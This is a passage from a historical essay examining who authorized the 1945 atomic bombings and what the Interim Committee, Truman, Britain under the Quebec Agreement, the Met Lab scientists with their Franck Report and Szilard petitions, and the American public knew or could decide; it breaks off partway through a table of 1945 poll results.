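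On June 1 the members met the heads of companies that had built and run the plants. According to Gosling, the industrialists strengthened the members' belief that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in production. Byrnes then proposed the wording of a recommendation, and the others agreed. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James F. Byrnes*, which quotes the historian Martin Sherwin's book, it called for using the bomb against Japan "as soon as possible," on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and "without prior warning." Byrnes also hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with and might let the United States dictate terms at the end of the war. Stimson had similar thoughts, and in May he had called the bomb a "master card" in diplomacy.

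Stimson took the recommendations to Truman on June 6. He also told Truman he had doubts about bombing whole cities, partly because it could harm the country's reputation and partly because the Air Forces might leave no suitable target for the new weapon. In the Franck Report, scientists at the Met Lab argued against a surprise attack. The committee confirmed its advice on June 21, after hearing its Scientific Panel's answer to the report.

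### Bard's dissent

Ralph Bard went along with the June 1 recommendation but later changed his mind. On June 27 he wrote a one-page memorandum proposing to warn Japan two or three days before the bomb was used. The United States would also give Japan some information about the bomb, assurances about the Emperor and notice that the Soviet Union might enter the war. Bard wanted the United States to keep its position as "a great humanitarian nation," and he suspected that the Japanese government was looking for an excuse to surrender. He admitted that nobody could know whether the proposal would work without trying it.

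Harrison sent the memorandum to Stimson the next day. Its path after that is less clear. The historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard put his case to Truman in person and that Truman said he had already considered the question of a warning thoroughly. Bernstein replies that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

Truman met his military chiefs on June 18 to review plans for invading Japan. McCloy recalled years later that he had proposed there letting Japan keep its emperor and, if that failed, revealing the bomb. He said that Truman was interested but Byrnes blocked the idea. On this discussion, the minutes refer only to "certain other matters," and Marshall's biographer Forrest Pogue wrote that McCloy raised the subject by asking why they shouldn't use the bomb. If McCloy remembered correctly, Truman heard an alternative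 from an official with access to all the facts, whereas Bard's objection, as far as the evidence shows, got no further than Stimson's office.

### Whether Truman decided

In his memoirs Truman claimed the decision as his own, but documents from the time offer less support for this than his account suggests. The only written order to use the bomb is a directive of July 25, 1945, which does not bear Truman's signature. Groves drafted it, and General Thomas Handy signed it in Marshall's place. It ordered the Air Forces to drop the first bomb on one of four cities when weather permitted after about August 3, and to drop more "as soon as made ready."

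In a note held in the Truman Library, Truman wrote that he had suggested giving Japan a chance to surrender after the test, and that "that plan was followed" until Japan refused. The United States, Britain and China did call on Japan to surrender in the Potsdam Declaration of July 26, which threatened "prompt and utter destruction" but did not mention an atomic bomb. The order to use the bomb, however, had been issued the day before. Truman recalled telling Stimson that the order would stand unless he sent word that Japan's answer was acceptable. He could still stop the attack, but it would go ahead if he did nothing.

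Stimson set out the official defense in *Harper's* in February 1947, answering critics such as the editor Norman Cousins at a time when John Hersey's report on the survivors of Hiroshima had disturbed many readers. He described an orderly process in which an expert committee deliberated, he reached the same view on his own as Secretary of War, and the President accepted his advice. He argued that the alternative was an invasion that might cost American forces alone over a million casualties, a figure historians still dispute, so the bomb was "our least abhorrent choice." But he also wrote that between 1941 and 1945 he had never heard any responsible member of the government suggest that atomic energy should not be used in the war. If he was right, nobody had to make the case for using the bomb, which seriously weakens his account of a considered choice.

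Many historians have accepted that remark. Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would and should use the bomb. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, calls Truman's decision one "not to override previous plans." Churchill wrote in his memoirs that whether to use it "was never even an issue." Alperovitz and Sherwin argue instead that Truman made "a real decision" because he had several combinations of diplomacy and force open to him. The two camps are partly answering different questions. Truman had alternatives, some of which Bard, Marshall and perhaps McCloy had described, but he may never have sat down to choose among them.

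Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, goes further and asks whether Truman understood the plan he did not override. His evidence begins with Kyoto, which the planners ranked first among their targets and which Stimson wanted to spare as a historic capital. According to Ross's (2026) review, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein thinks that Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and that Truman came away believing he had chosen a military base over a city. This was Truman's only intervention before the bombings, and on this account it rested on a mistaken belief about the target.

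In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, a summary of the book, Wellerstein argues that Truman did not learn what Hiroshima was until August 8, two days after the attack, and had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki. Groves's April report is consistent with this, since anyone relying on its timing would have expected a second bomb weeks after the first rather than three days later. On August 10 Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission, and told his cabinet that he was horrified at killing "all those kids." Wellerstein regards the order as Truman's first properly informed decision about the bomb.

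Some of this is hard to prove, and Wellerstein presents it as more likely than not. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, reports his point that Stimson's notes of his briefings never show him telling Truman that civilians would die, and that a sample announcement drafted for the President named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target. But Stimson had told Truman in April that one bomb could destroy a city, and had raised the killing of civilians on June 6, though in connection with ordinary bombing. Truman wrote in his diary on July 25 that the target would be soldiers and sailors, "not women and children." Bernstein and the historian Richard Frank take the entry to mean either that he did not understand the weapon or that he was deceiving himself. Because Truman had been told that the bomb could destroy a city, he had some duty to ask what was in the target cities.

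If Wellerstein is right, presidential authority does little to legitimize the bombing, because Truman was the only elected person in the chain of command and he approved something other than what happened. A defender can reply that wartime presidents delegate, that Truman had chosen to trust Stimson, and that he had the power to stop the operation at any time, as he did on August 10. The reply doesn't show that anyone had given him the information he needed to use that power before then.

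### The British veto

The British government also had a formal say. Groves had thought the early exchange of information with Britain was a poor bargain for the United States, and the Americans suspended it. To restart it, Roosevelt and Churchill signed the five-clause *Quebec Agreement* on August 19, 1943. They called the work by its British code name, Tube Alloys.

1. Neither country would ever use the weapon against the other.
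2. Neither would use it against third parties without the other's consent.
3. Neither would give information about it to third parties except by mutual consent.
4. Because the United States was carrying most of the cost of production, the President would decide what commercial benefits Britain should have after the war. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the President thought fair.
5. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian, would agree on the program of work, share out scarce materials and settle disputes. The two countries would exchange research freely, but information about building and running the big plants only by special arrangement.

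The second clause of the Quebec Agreement gave the United States and Britain each a veto over using the bomb against another country. Because only the United States was building bombs, this was in practice a British veto on an American weapon. Under the third clause, neither leader could tell Stalin about the bomb without the other's consent.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement as heads of government without sending the text to the Senate or to Parliament, so the veto belonged to a government rather than to the public. Churchill sent a copy to the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, "for his most secret information," according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1943). The agreement was published as a government paper only in 1954, according to its entry in UK Parliament's treaty database, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

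The Hyde Park memorandum of September 1944 was even more secret. Besides the sentence on Japan, it rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to seek international control, and it called for inquiries into the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had been urging something similar. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department history by Arneson, quotes its promise that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement." Roosevelt did not tell Stimson or Bush about the memorandum. After he died, his successor's staff could not find the American copy, which had gone into the files of Roosevelt's naval aide, and the British had to supply another.

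On June 21, three weeks after recommending that the United States use the bomb, the Interim Committee advised revoking the consent clause. Burr sees this as an impulse toward unilateral control that predated the first use of the weapon. But the clause stayed in force, and the Americans complied with it. At the Pentagon on July 4, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee that the British government concurred in the use of the weapon against Japan, and the committee "took note" (Bundy and Makins 1945, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*). The committee then discussed what Truman might tell Stalin.

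Churchill consented to the bomb's use without consulting his full Cabinet, twelve days before the Trinity test showed that the plutonium bomb worked. Britain held a general election the next day, July 5, and voters did not know what their government had agreed to. Still, Britain was the only government the Americans asked for permission. A Canadian minister was present, but Canada had no veto.

Most members of Congress learned nothing of the agreement until after the war. They passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which sharply restricted the sharing of atomic information, without knowing what Roosevelt had promised Britain. In May 1947 Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the agreement in closed session. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper were appalled that a foreign government could veto the use of an American weapon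 and wanted the clause removed.

The secrecy of the Quebec Agreement made it awkward to replace. In 1946 the British proposed basing cooperation on conclusions recorded in the Combined Policy Committee's minutes. The American members objected that this would change the agreement, and that the United Nations Charter would require them to report the change. Lovett (1947) reported in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London* that by December 1947 the Joint Committee had reviewed the negotiating plan and was "entirely sympathetic." Despite the earlier American objection, on January 7, 1948, the three governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a *modus vivendi*, an informal interim arrangement, recorded in the Combined Policy Committee's minutes.

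In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, a draft of his remarks to the Joint Committee two weeks later, Lovett (1948) was pleased with the bargain. The United States would get all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years and part of Britain's stockpile, and Britain would get information in a limited number of fields. He contrasted the new paper with the "mysterious under-cover arrangements" of the war, explained that it did not need the Senate's approval, and said he hoped not to have to hand out copies.

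The legislators had a much better claim to have consented to this arrangement than to anything in 1943, because officials had consulted them beforehand and they knew what was in it. The arrangement removed the only formal check that another country had on American use of the bomb. In December 1950, after Truman told reporters that the use of atomic weapons in Korea was under active consideration, Churchill's successor, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask for a promise of consultation. The published statement instead expressed Truman's hope that the weapon would never be needed and his desire to keep the Prime Minister informed.

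## The scientists' objections before Hiroshima

Ralph Bard could send his doubts to Stimson because he sat on the Interim Committee. Most of the scientists who built the bomb had no such access, and those who tried hardest to get it worked at the Met Lab in Chicago. Nina Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, writes that the Met Lab had largely solved its main problems, so its staff had time to discuss the years after the war while Los Alamos raced to finish the weapon. The Army still made discussion difficult by ordering the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes. One of them, John Simpson, recalled that security kept him from knowing that his seniors were debating the same questions.

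### Szilard's attempts to reach the President

Leo Szilard had helped to start the project in 1939 through Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, and in March 1945 he turned to Einstein again, asking for an introduction to the President. He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt arguing that the bomb would matter far more after the war than during it. He warned that other countries could smuggle bombs into American cities by truck and set them off later, and that the United States, with its long coastline, could hardly stop them.

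In 1939 Szilard had been free to explain everything to Einstein, but by March 1945 the secrecy rules forbade it. Einstein (1945), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 3/25/45*, had to tell Roosevelt that he did not know what Szilard wanted to say. He understood only that Szilard was worried about the lack of contact between the scientists and the Cabinet members who made policy. According to Byers, Roosevelt died with the letter unopened on his desk.

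Szilard next tried to see Truman through an acquaintance with connections in Kansas City, but got an appointment with James Byrnes instead. Szilard wanted to discuss an international agreement to control atomic energy, while Byrnes wanted to talk about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary. As Szilard remembered it, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable." On June 1, Byrnes proposed that the United States use the bomb without warning.

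Groves didn't want anyone to have second thoughts. On March 27 Under Secretary of War Patterson asked him whether anybody was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves had heard of nobody. He told Patterson that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorized the work. According to Groves's notes, which Byers quotes, the two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but that they would still need to go ahead.

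### The Franck Report

On June 2 Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab and sat on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, told his staff about the committee. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), he reported its conclusions, but Byers thinks he did not mention its advice to use the bomb immediately. The scientists' reply fits Byers's version better, because they wrote as if the matter were still open. If she is right, they spent a week arguing against a recommendation they did not know the committee had made.

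Seven scientists signed the Franck Report, dated June 11, 1945. James Franck, a Nobel physicist and refugee from Germany, chaired the group. The others were Leo Szilard, Glenn Seaborg, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, J. C. Stearns and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report. Rabinowitch later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on Japan.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) started from the claim that the United States could not keep its secret for more than a few years. Physicists everywhere knew the basic facts of fission. The British knew nearly as much as the Americans, the French could catch up quickly, and the Russians had understood the implications by 1940. The United States also could not corner the supply of uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and was bound to have some.

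The Franck Report predicted that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the weapon, unless governments agreed to prevent it. It estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even. The forecast was good, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, but it was made without knowledge of how much help Soviet spies were giving.

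The Franck Report of June 1945 argued that the United States would be at a disadvantage in a nuclear arms race, even if it had more and better bombs. A rival who feared being outgunned might strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in major cities beforehand. The report estimated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles, and that an enemy could easily pick a hundred areas of five square miles each whose loss would stagger the country. Without a treaty, it argued, the only protection was to scatter the country's cities and factories. The scientists put little faith in the threat of retaliation. Governments later came to rely on it, and no country has yet attacked an American city with a nuclear weapon.

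The Franck Report's argument about Japan rested on the premise that only a treaty could protect the United States, so it mattered how other countries first learned of the bomb. A government that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly released it would find it very hard to persuade anyone that it wanted such weapons abolished. Franck and colleagues expected this distrust from allies and neutral countries as well as from Russia. They also doubted that the American public would approve of using the bomb if it knew the facts. The United States had not used its large stocks of poison gas, and polls had found that the public opposed using gas even to shorten the war with Japan.

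The Franck Report proposed setting off the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations, then the name of the wartime alliance as well as the organization it was founding. The United States could then offer to give up the weapon if others joined in controlling it. The report allowed for using the bomb on Japan after the demonstration if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps following an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a particular area.

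The Franck Report gave different advice if a treaty looked unlikely. In that case, it said, the United States should delay even a demonstration of the bomb, because a demonstration would start an arms race. The country could use the time to build a large stockpile over five or six years. This is the least comfortable part of the report, since it would have meant hiding the bomb for longer. The report acknowledged that Congress and the public might not pay for a weapon they had never heard of, and that a leak would make other nations more suspicious than ever.

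The Franck Report made one large technical mistake. It described the first bombs as small and inefficient, called it doubtful that they could break Japan's will to resist, and predicted that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT was ten years away. The Trinity test produced about that yield five weeks later. The report's case for a treaty doesn't depend on the figure, but its claim that a surprise attack would gain little was weaker than the scientists thought.

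### The authors' standing, and the censors

The seven wrote that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy." But for five years they had been a small group of citizens aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware," and they thought this knowledge obliged them to offer suggestions. They wanted the country's highest political leaders to make the decision after considering public opinion at home and abroad.

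The public did not see any of this until the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the Franck Report in May 1946. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) calls the report the seminal document on nuclear arms control. Rabinowitch had needed the Army's permission to publish it, and the Manhattan Project's censors required eight changes. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares the original and published texts. Some of the changes were made for technical reasons. The censors removed references to thorium, whose supplies Groves had been trying to buy up, and changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand," probably because the larger number hinted at a hydrogen bomb.

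Other cuts to the Franck Report were purely political. The censors struck out a sentence on the fateful importance of how the world first learned of the bomb, and another warning that surprise use might destroy all chance of a treaty. Where the report said the decision should not be left to "military tacticians," they substituted a phrase about military tactics. They inked over one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could not read it until he found the original in the National Archives in 2014. It seems to warn that a surprise attack would make other countries see the United States as "a nascent Germany," though Wellerstein is unsure of the word "nascent."

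Somebody also changed the outdated passages. The published text, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), describes the 20,000-ton bomb as already possible and omits the sentence doubting that the first bombs could break Japan's will. Readers in 1946 therefore got a document that looked more far-sighted about the weapon, and less blunt about the United States, than the one Franck had taken to Washington.

### The Scientific Panel's answer

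Franck went to Washington on June 12 to give the report to Stimson. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide told him untruthfully that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. In a covering memorandum, Compton complained that the report did not mention the lives the bomb would probably save, and that it ignored the risk that, if the bomb were not used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one.

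Compton's memorandum to Stimson complained that the Franck Report ignored the lives the bomb might save and the warning its use would give the world. He was wrong about the lives, because the report said that a loss of trust might outweigh "the saving of American lives." The report also proposed a demonstration before all the United Nations, which was meant to supply the warning. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report itself. If he read only Compton's memorandum, he got a poor summary of it.

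The Interim Committee asked its Scientific Panel about the first use of the bomb, and Oppenheimer signed the answer for the four members on June 16. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel reported that fellow scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others wanted the military use most likely to bring surrender. The panel sided with those who favored military use: "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war."

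The Franck Report, however, had proposed a demonstration mainly to make a treaty possible. On that subject, the Panel wrote only that supporters of military use believed it would improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The Panel said it was "closer" to this view but gave no reason. Its whole reply was about a page long.

The Panel agreed with part of the Chicago case. It recommended telling Russia, France and China, before the weapon was used, that the United States had made considerable progress on it and would welcome suggestions on cooperation. The four men were nearly as modest about their own authority as the seven in Chicago. They claimed "no proprietary rights" over atomic energy and no special competence in the political, social and military problems it raised, although they had just told the government that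 it had no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

On June 21 the Interim Committee sided with the Panel and reaffirmed its advice of June 1. The wording that Ptak (2008) prints allowed the target to be a military installation or a war plant, still with homes close by. The committee took up less of the Panel's advice about other countries. According to OSTI, it advised Truman to mention to the Soviet leaders at Potsdam in July that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon on Japan, which fell well short of inviting their suggestions. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, judges that neither the Panel nor the committee seriously considered the Franck Report's proposals for international control.

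### Three petitions

After the Franck Report failed, Szilard turned to a petition. He had little hope of changing the decision, but he wanted as many scientists as possible to go on record against the bombing on moral grounds. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), drafted on July 3, called atomic bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities." He pointed out that American aircraft were already bombing Japanese cities in a way the American public had condemned when Germany did it to English cities. He asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs in that phase of the war.

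Szilard sent copies of his petition to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a covering letter. *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945) argues that the scientists in particular had to speak. Many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, though a German who protested risked his life, while the scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure. And because the American people did not know there was a choice to make, only those working on the project could form an opinion about it.

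Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed the July 3 draft of Szilard's petition. Szilard then rewrote it to win more support, dropping the passage about ruthlessness. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated July 17, the day after the Trinity test. It conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare." It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused, and in that case to decide in the light of the moral responsibilities involved.

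The softer wording added only a few signatures. The published list has 70 names, while other counts run from 67 to 69. The signers range from the laboratory's assistant director and the leading physicist Eugene Wigner to junior chemists and a technician. Of the seven scientists who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and Nickson signed.

Wigner carried the petition to Oak Ridge, where the scientists wrote their own version. Howard Gest, a young chemist there who signed it, examined the originals decades later. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counts at least 67 signatures, not the 88 an earlier writer reported. The Oak Ridge signers wanted the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it "without restriction," so that the Japanese could consider what refusing to surrender would mean, but they did not insist on surrender terms. A petition dated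 July 13 has 18 more signatures, which brings Gest's total for the three petitions to about 152.

Nobody collected signatures at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating the petition. Teller later wrote that he regretted not circulating it, though the historian Martin Sherwin found evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer at the time. The people closest to finishing the bomb therefore did not go on record for or against its use.

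Scientists who favored using the bomb also had serious arguments. Compton thought that it might save lives, and that people would take the danger of another war seriously only after seeing what the bomb did in this one. He was also more comfortable with American power than Franck's group was. In a 1946 essay quoted by Byers, he proposed a world police force with atomic bombs and said the United States had a duty to help set it up while its monopoly lasted. Franck and Szilard, who had both fled Europe, had much less trust in what a single government would do with such a weapon.

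### The Met Lab poll

Compton also asked Farrington Daniels, who ran the laboratory under him, to find out what the staff thought. Daniels gave the questions in person to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups. Each person put the number of their chosen option in an envelope. Daniels then destroyed the copies. He reported the vote to Compton in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) as follows.

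| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way that is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a renewed opportunity to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
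| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |
| Total | 150 | 100% |

The transcript dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18," but July 18, 1945, was a Wednesday. Thursday, July 12, is more likely, since Ptak also puts the vote before the Trinity test. About two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections Daniels polled took part. He left out the Argonne Laboratory and the patent division.

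People have drawn opposite conclusions from these numbers. Options 1 to 3 all allow the bomb's eventual use against Japan, so 87 percent accepted military use. Options 2 and 3 both put a demonstration first, so 72 percent wanted one before full use. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the officer in charge of the Manhattan District, combined options 1 and 2 and later wrote that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting." Compton said he voted with the majority, for using the bomb "no more drastically than needed to bring surrender."

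The disagreement is over what "military demonstration in Japan" meant. A voter could have taken it to mean an explosion over an empty bay, an attack on a naval base after a warning, or the bombing of one city followed by a pause. On the last reading, Hiroshima was the demonstration. But the option also included a chance to surrender before "full use," which suggests that its supporters had in mind something less than the destruction of a city. The United States bombed Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima, which left Japan little time to surrender. The question was also vague because it referred to "any new weapons that may develop" in the war with Japan, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*.

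In the poll, only 15 percent chose the option closest to what the Interim Committee had recommended. Daniels didn't ask about the attack on Hiroshima, so the results don't show whether most of the others opposed it.

### What happened to Szilard's petition

Groves took Szilard's campaign seriously. On July 4 he wrote to Churchill's science adviser asking how to combat Szilard and his colleagues. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, the FBI was already following Szilard.

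Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the petition through official channels, and he reluctantly agreed. According to Gest, he gave it to Compton on July 19 in a sealed envelope addressed to the President. He asked that only the person authorized to open the President's mail open it. Compton sent it to Nichols, who forwarded it to Groves on July 25, the day General Handy signed the order to use the bomb. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office a week later, on August 1.

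Nichols recommended sending everything to the President "with the proper comments" because he thought this would help control scientists who had political ideas about the weapon and keep them in proper channels. He also told Groves that the petitions and the poll, taken together, "generally support the present plans for use of the weapon." That claim exaggerates the poll results and is false of Szilard's petition.

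George Harrison, in Stimson's office, put the papers, including Szilard's petition, in the secret file. Captain Gordon Arneson, who kept the Interim Committee's records, gave the reasons in a memorandum of May 1946. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled whether to use the bomb, that the scientists had had an adequate chance to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that sending the papers to the White House would have served no "useful purpose", with the President out of the country. Arneson described the petition as urging the United States not to use the bomb in the present war, which left out the condition Szilard had added to win support. Truman's absence was a weak excuse, since he was in constant touch with Washington from Potsdam.

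Truman almost certainly never saw the petition before Hiroshima, and no later comment on it by him or Stimson has turned up. Truman may still have considered a demonstration. His aide Clark Clifford wrote in 1991 that Truman told him he had, but had decided it would not be enough after so terrible a war. Clifford also wrote that nobody had presented Truman with the full argument for a demonstration.

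After the war Szilard tried to make the petition public, but an officer told him that Groves wanted it classified Secret again. Szilard insisted that it contained no secrets and asked for the reason in writing. He got a three-page letter, itself stamped Secret. The officer guessed that Groves did not want readers to conclude that there had been dissension in the project. The government declassified the petition in 1958. Two later lists in the archives sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and note when many of them left the project. In notes to the petition, Gene Dannen treats these lists as evidence of retaliation. His suspicion is reasonable, but the lists alone don't prove that anyone lost a job for signing.

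### Could a demonstration have worked?

Officials briefly considered a demonstration. The historian Robert Norris, whom the Nuclear Museum cites, lists six options for using the bomb, two of which were demonstrations, one before observers and one against a military target. But the Panel named no site, observers or date in its reply, and it did not explain why every possible demonstration would fail.

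A demonstration probably would not have ended the war by itself. The Interim Committee's worry about a dud was reasonable, since the plutonium bomb was untested until July 16 and a failure would have encouraged the people in Tokyo who wanted to fight on. The United States also had very few bombs. The Japanese government did not surrender in the three days after Hiroshima. That was barely enough time to find out what had happened there, but leaders who did not surrender after losing a city would hardly have done so after an explosion on an empty island.

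A failed demonstration would still have left the other options open. The invasion was due to begin on November 1, twelve weeks after Hiroshima, and Truman could have ordered an attack at any point in between. The delay would have used up one bomb and reduced the shock of a later attack, and soldiers and civilians would have gone on dying in the meantime. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without the bomb, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Historians still dispute that finding. Szilard came to think that the argument about demonstrations missed the point. In 1960 he said that threatening violence to force a sudden end to the war was as immoral as using it, and that the United States should have negotiated.

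It is harder to judge whether a demonstration would have helped bring about a treaty. Franck and colleagues thought only a lack of mutual trust stood in the way of one. They didn't know that Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for more than two years. Stalin already knew his allies were building the bomb and hiding it from him, and a demonstration could not have undone that. It would have spared the United States the reputation of having used the weapon first on a city, and given other governments something to discuss before the bomb had killed anyone. That might have improved the chances of an agreement, but no evidence shows that Stalin would have given up his own program in return.

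### Were the scientists owed a hearing?

The scientists' claim to a hearing does not depend on whether they were right about demonstrations. They acknowledged that they had no right to decide the matter, and they knew little about Japan's military position or its diplomacy. Szilard wrote in his covering letter that the project's workers were "a sample of the population," but a few hundred physicists and chemists were a highly unrepresentative one. Nobody polled the soldiers waiting to invade Japan, who had more at stake than anyone in Chicago.

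Arneson argued in his defense that the scientists had been heard through the Scientific Panel. This is partly true of the Franck Report. The Panel conveyed the Chicago view in two sentences, and the Interim Committee considered the subject again before confirming its advice. But all four Panel members held senior posts in the project, and Compton had already criticized the report in his covering memorandum. Arneson's defense does not apply to the petition at all, because Szilard drafted it weeks after the Panel replied and it made a different request.

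The petition also differed from an ordinary letter to the President because its signers had no other lawful way to make their case. The Franck Report carried a warning on its first page that passing it to an unauthorized person was a crime under the Espionage Act. Szilard could not take his argument to a newspaper or a senator, and he had not even been able to explain it to Einstein. The government had closed every other route, so it had a duty to keep the official one open. Groves and Harrison failed in that duty, whatever they thought of the argument.

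The petition probably would have changed nothing, and a defender of Truman can argue that he met its main condition without having read it. The Potsdam Declaration of July 26 published surrender terms, including a promise that disarmed soldiers could go home to peaceful lives, and Japan did not accept them. But the Declaration left out the future of the Emperor, and the order to use the bomb came a day before it. The signers were still owed a hearing, which only required someone to put the petition in front of Truman. He could have read it in five minutes, disagreed with it and let the bombing go ahead.

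## What Congress and the public could decide after Hiroshima

Most Americans learned that their government had built an atomic bomb only after it used one on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Defenders of the project can argue that the country consented afterwards, since people read about the program and approved of it in polls, and Congress passed a law to govern it a year later. This is *ratification after the fact*, in which a legislature or public approves something already done in its name. Its worth depends on what people knew when they approved and whether they could still have refused.

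### What the government told the public

The War Department wrote the announcement before the attack. An editors' note to *White House Press Release on Hiroshima* (1945) records that Truman received the text on July 30. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves had first given the job to William Laurence, a *New York Times* science reporter and the only journalist he let into the project, but rejected his fifteen-page draft. Arthur Page, an AT&T vice president and friend of Stimson, took over. Restricted Data describes Page as one of the fathers of corporate public relations.

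In the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945), Truman announced that a single bomb had hit Hiroshima and "destroyed its usefulness to the enemy." He put the project's cost at $2 billion and promised to ask Congress for a commission to control atomic power. He gave no estimate of the dead. Gosling writes that Americans were astounded to discover a secret enterprise that was comparable in size to the car industry and employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

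On August 12 the government published Smyth's history of the project. Smyth recalled in an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency that Groves's adviser Richard Tolman had checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph against rules on what it could include. Truman, who had not signed the order to drop the bomb, made the final decision to release the history, on the advice of Stimson, Bush, Groves and others.

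Smyth and Groves wanted the report for opposite reasons. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens could carry out their responsibility for national policy wisely "only if they are informed." Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed or obtained more information without authorization faced severe penalties. Wellerstein (2012) sets the two passages side by side in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*. In a comment on that piece, Groves's biographer Robert Norris explains that Groves wanted to make clear what former employees could and could not discuss.

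Groves and Conant let Smyth keep the basic nuclear physics but had him remove the metallurgy of plutonium, much of the chemistry, and the bomb design work. The design work included implosion, the method the Nagasaki bomb used to squeeze plutonium with explosives. Hanford got only two paragraphs, although it had used a fifth of the project's resources. But Groves wanted more people's names in the text, because he feared that scientists who felt slighted would give away secrets while claiming credit.

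The public therefore learned a good deal about how fission works and much less about who had decided what. In his last chapter, the *General Summary* reprinted by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Smyth admitted that military security had given Congress and the people no chance to debate the questions the bomb raised, and wrote that in a free country the people should settle them through their representatives. He also assured readers that the scientists' conclusions had gone to the highest authorities, but the petition that Szilard circulated in July 1945 had not reached them. Readers in August 1945 knew nothing of the petition, Bard's dissent or the British veto.

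American censors also restricted news of what the bombs had done to people. According to Literary Hub's *After Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, they blocked a dispatch from Nagasaki by the reporter George Weller, who had seen patients without visible wounds die of causes that baffled their doctors. Another journalist, Wilfred Burchett, got his story out, and it caused a stir. Groves and his colleagues responded by briefing Laurence, who had returned to the *Times*. On September 12 Laurence quoted Groves as saying that if the Japanese claim of radiation deaths was true, "the number was very small."

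### How the public judged the bombings

Between August 10 and 15, 1945, Gallup asked Americans, "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" Gallup (2005) reports that 85 percent approved, 10 percent disapproved and 5 percent had no opinion. The interviews started the day after the bombing of Nagasaki and ended the day after Japan surrendered, so respondents had little but the official account to go on, and many had just learned that their relatives would be coming home.

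That autumn *Fortune* magazine asked people which of four opinions of the bombings was closest to their own, and it published the answers in November. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1945) prints them.

| What the United States should have done | Share |
|---|---|
| Used no atomic bombs | 4.5% |
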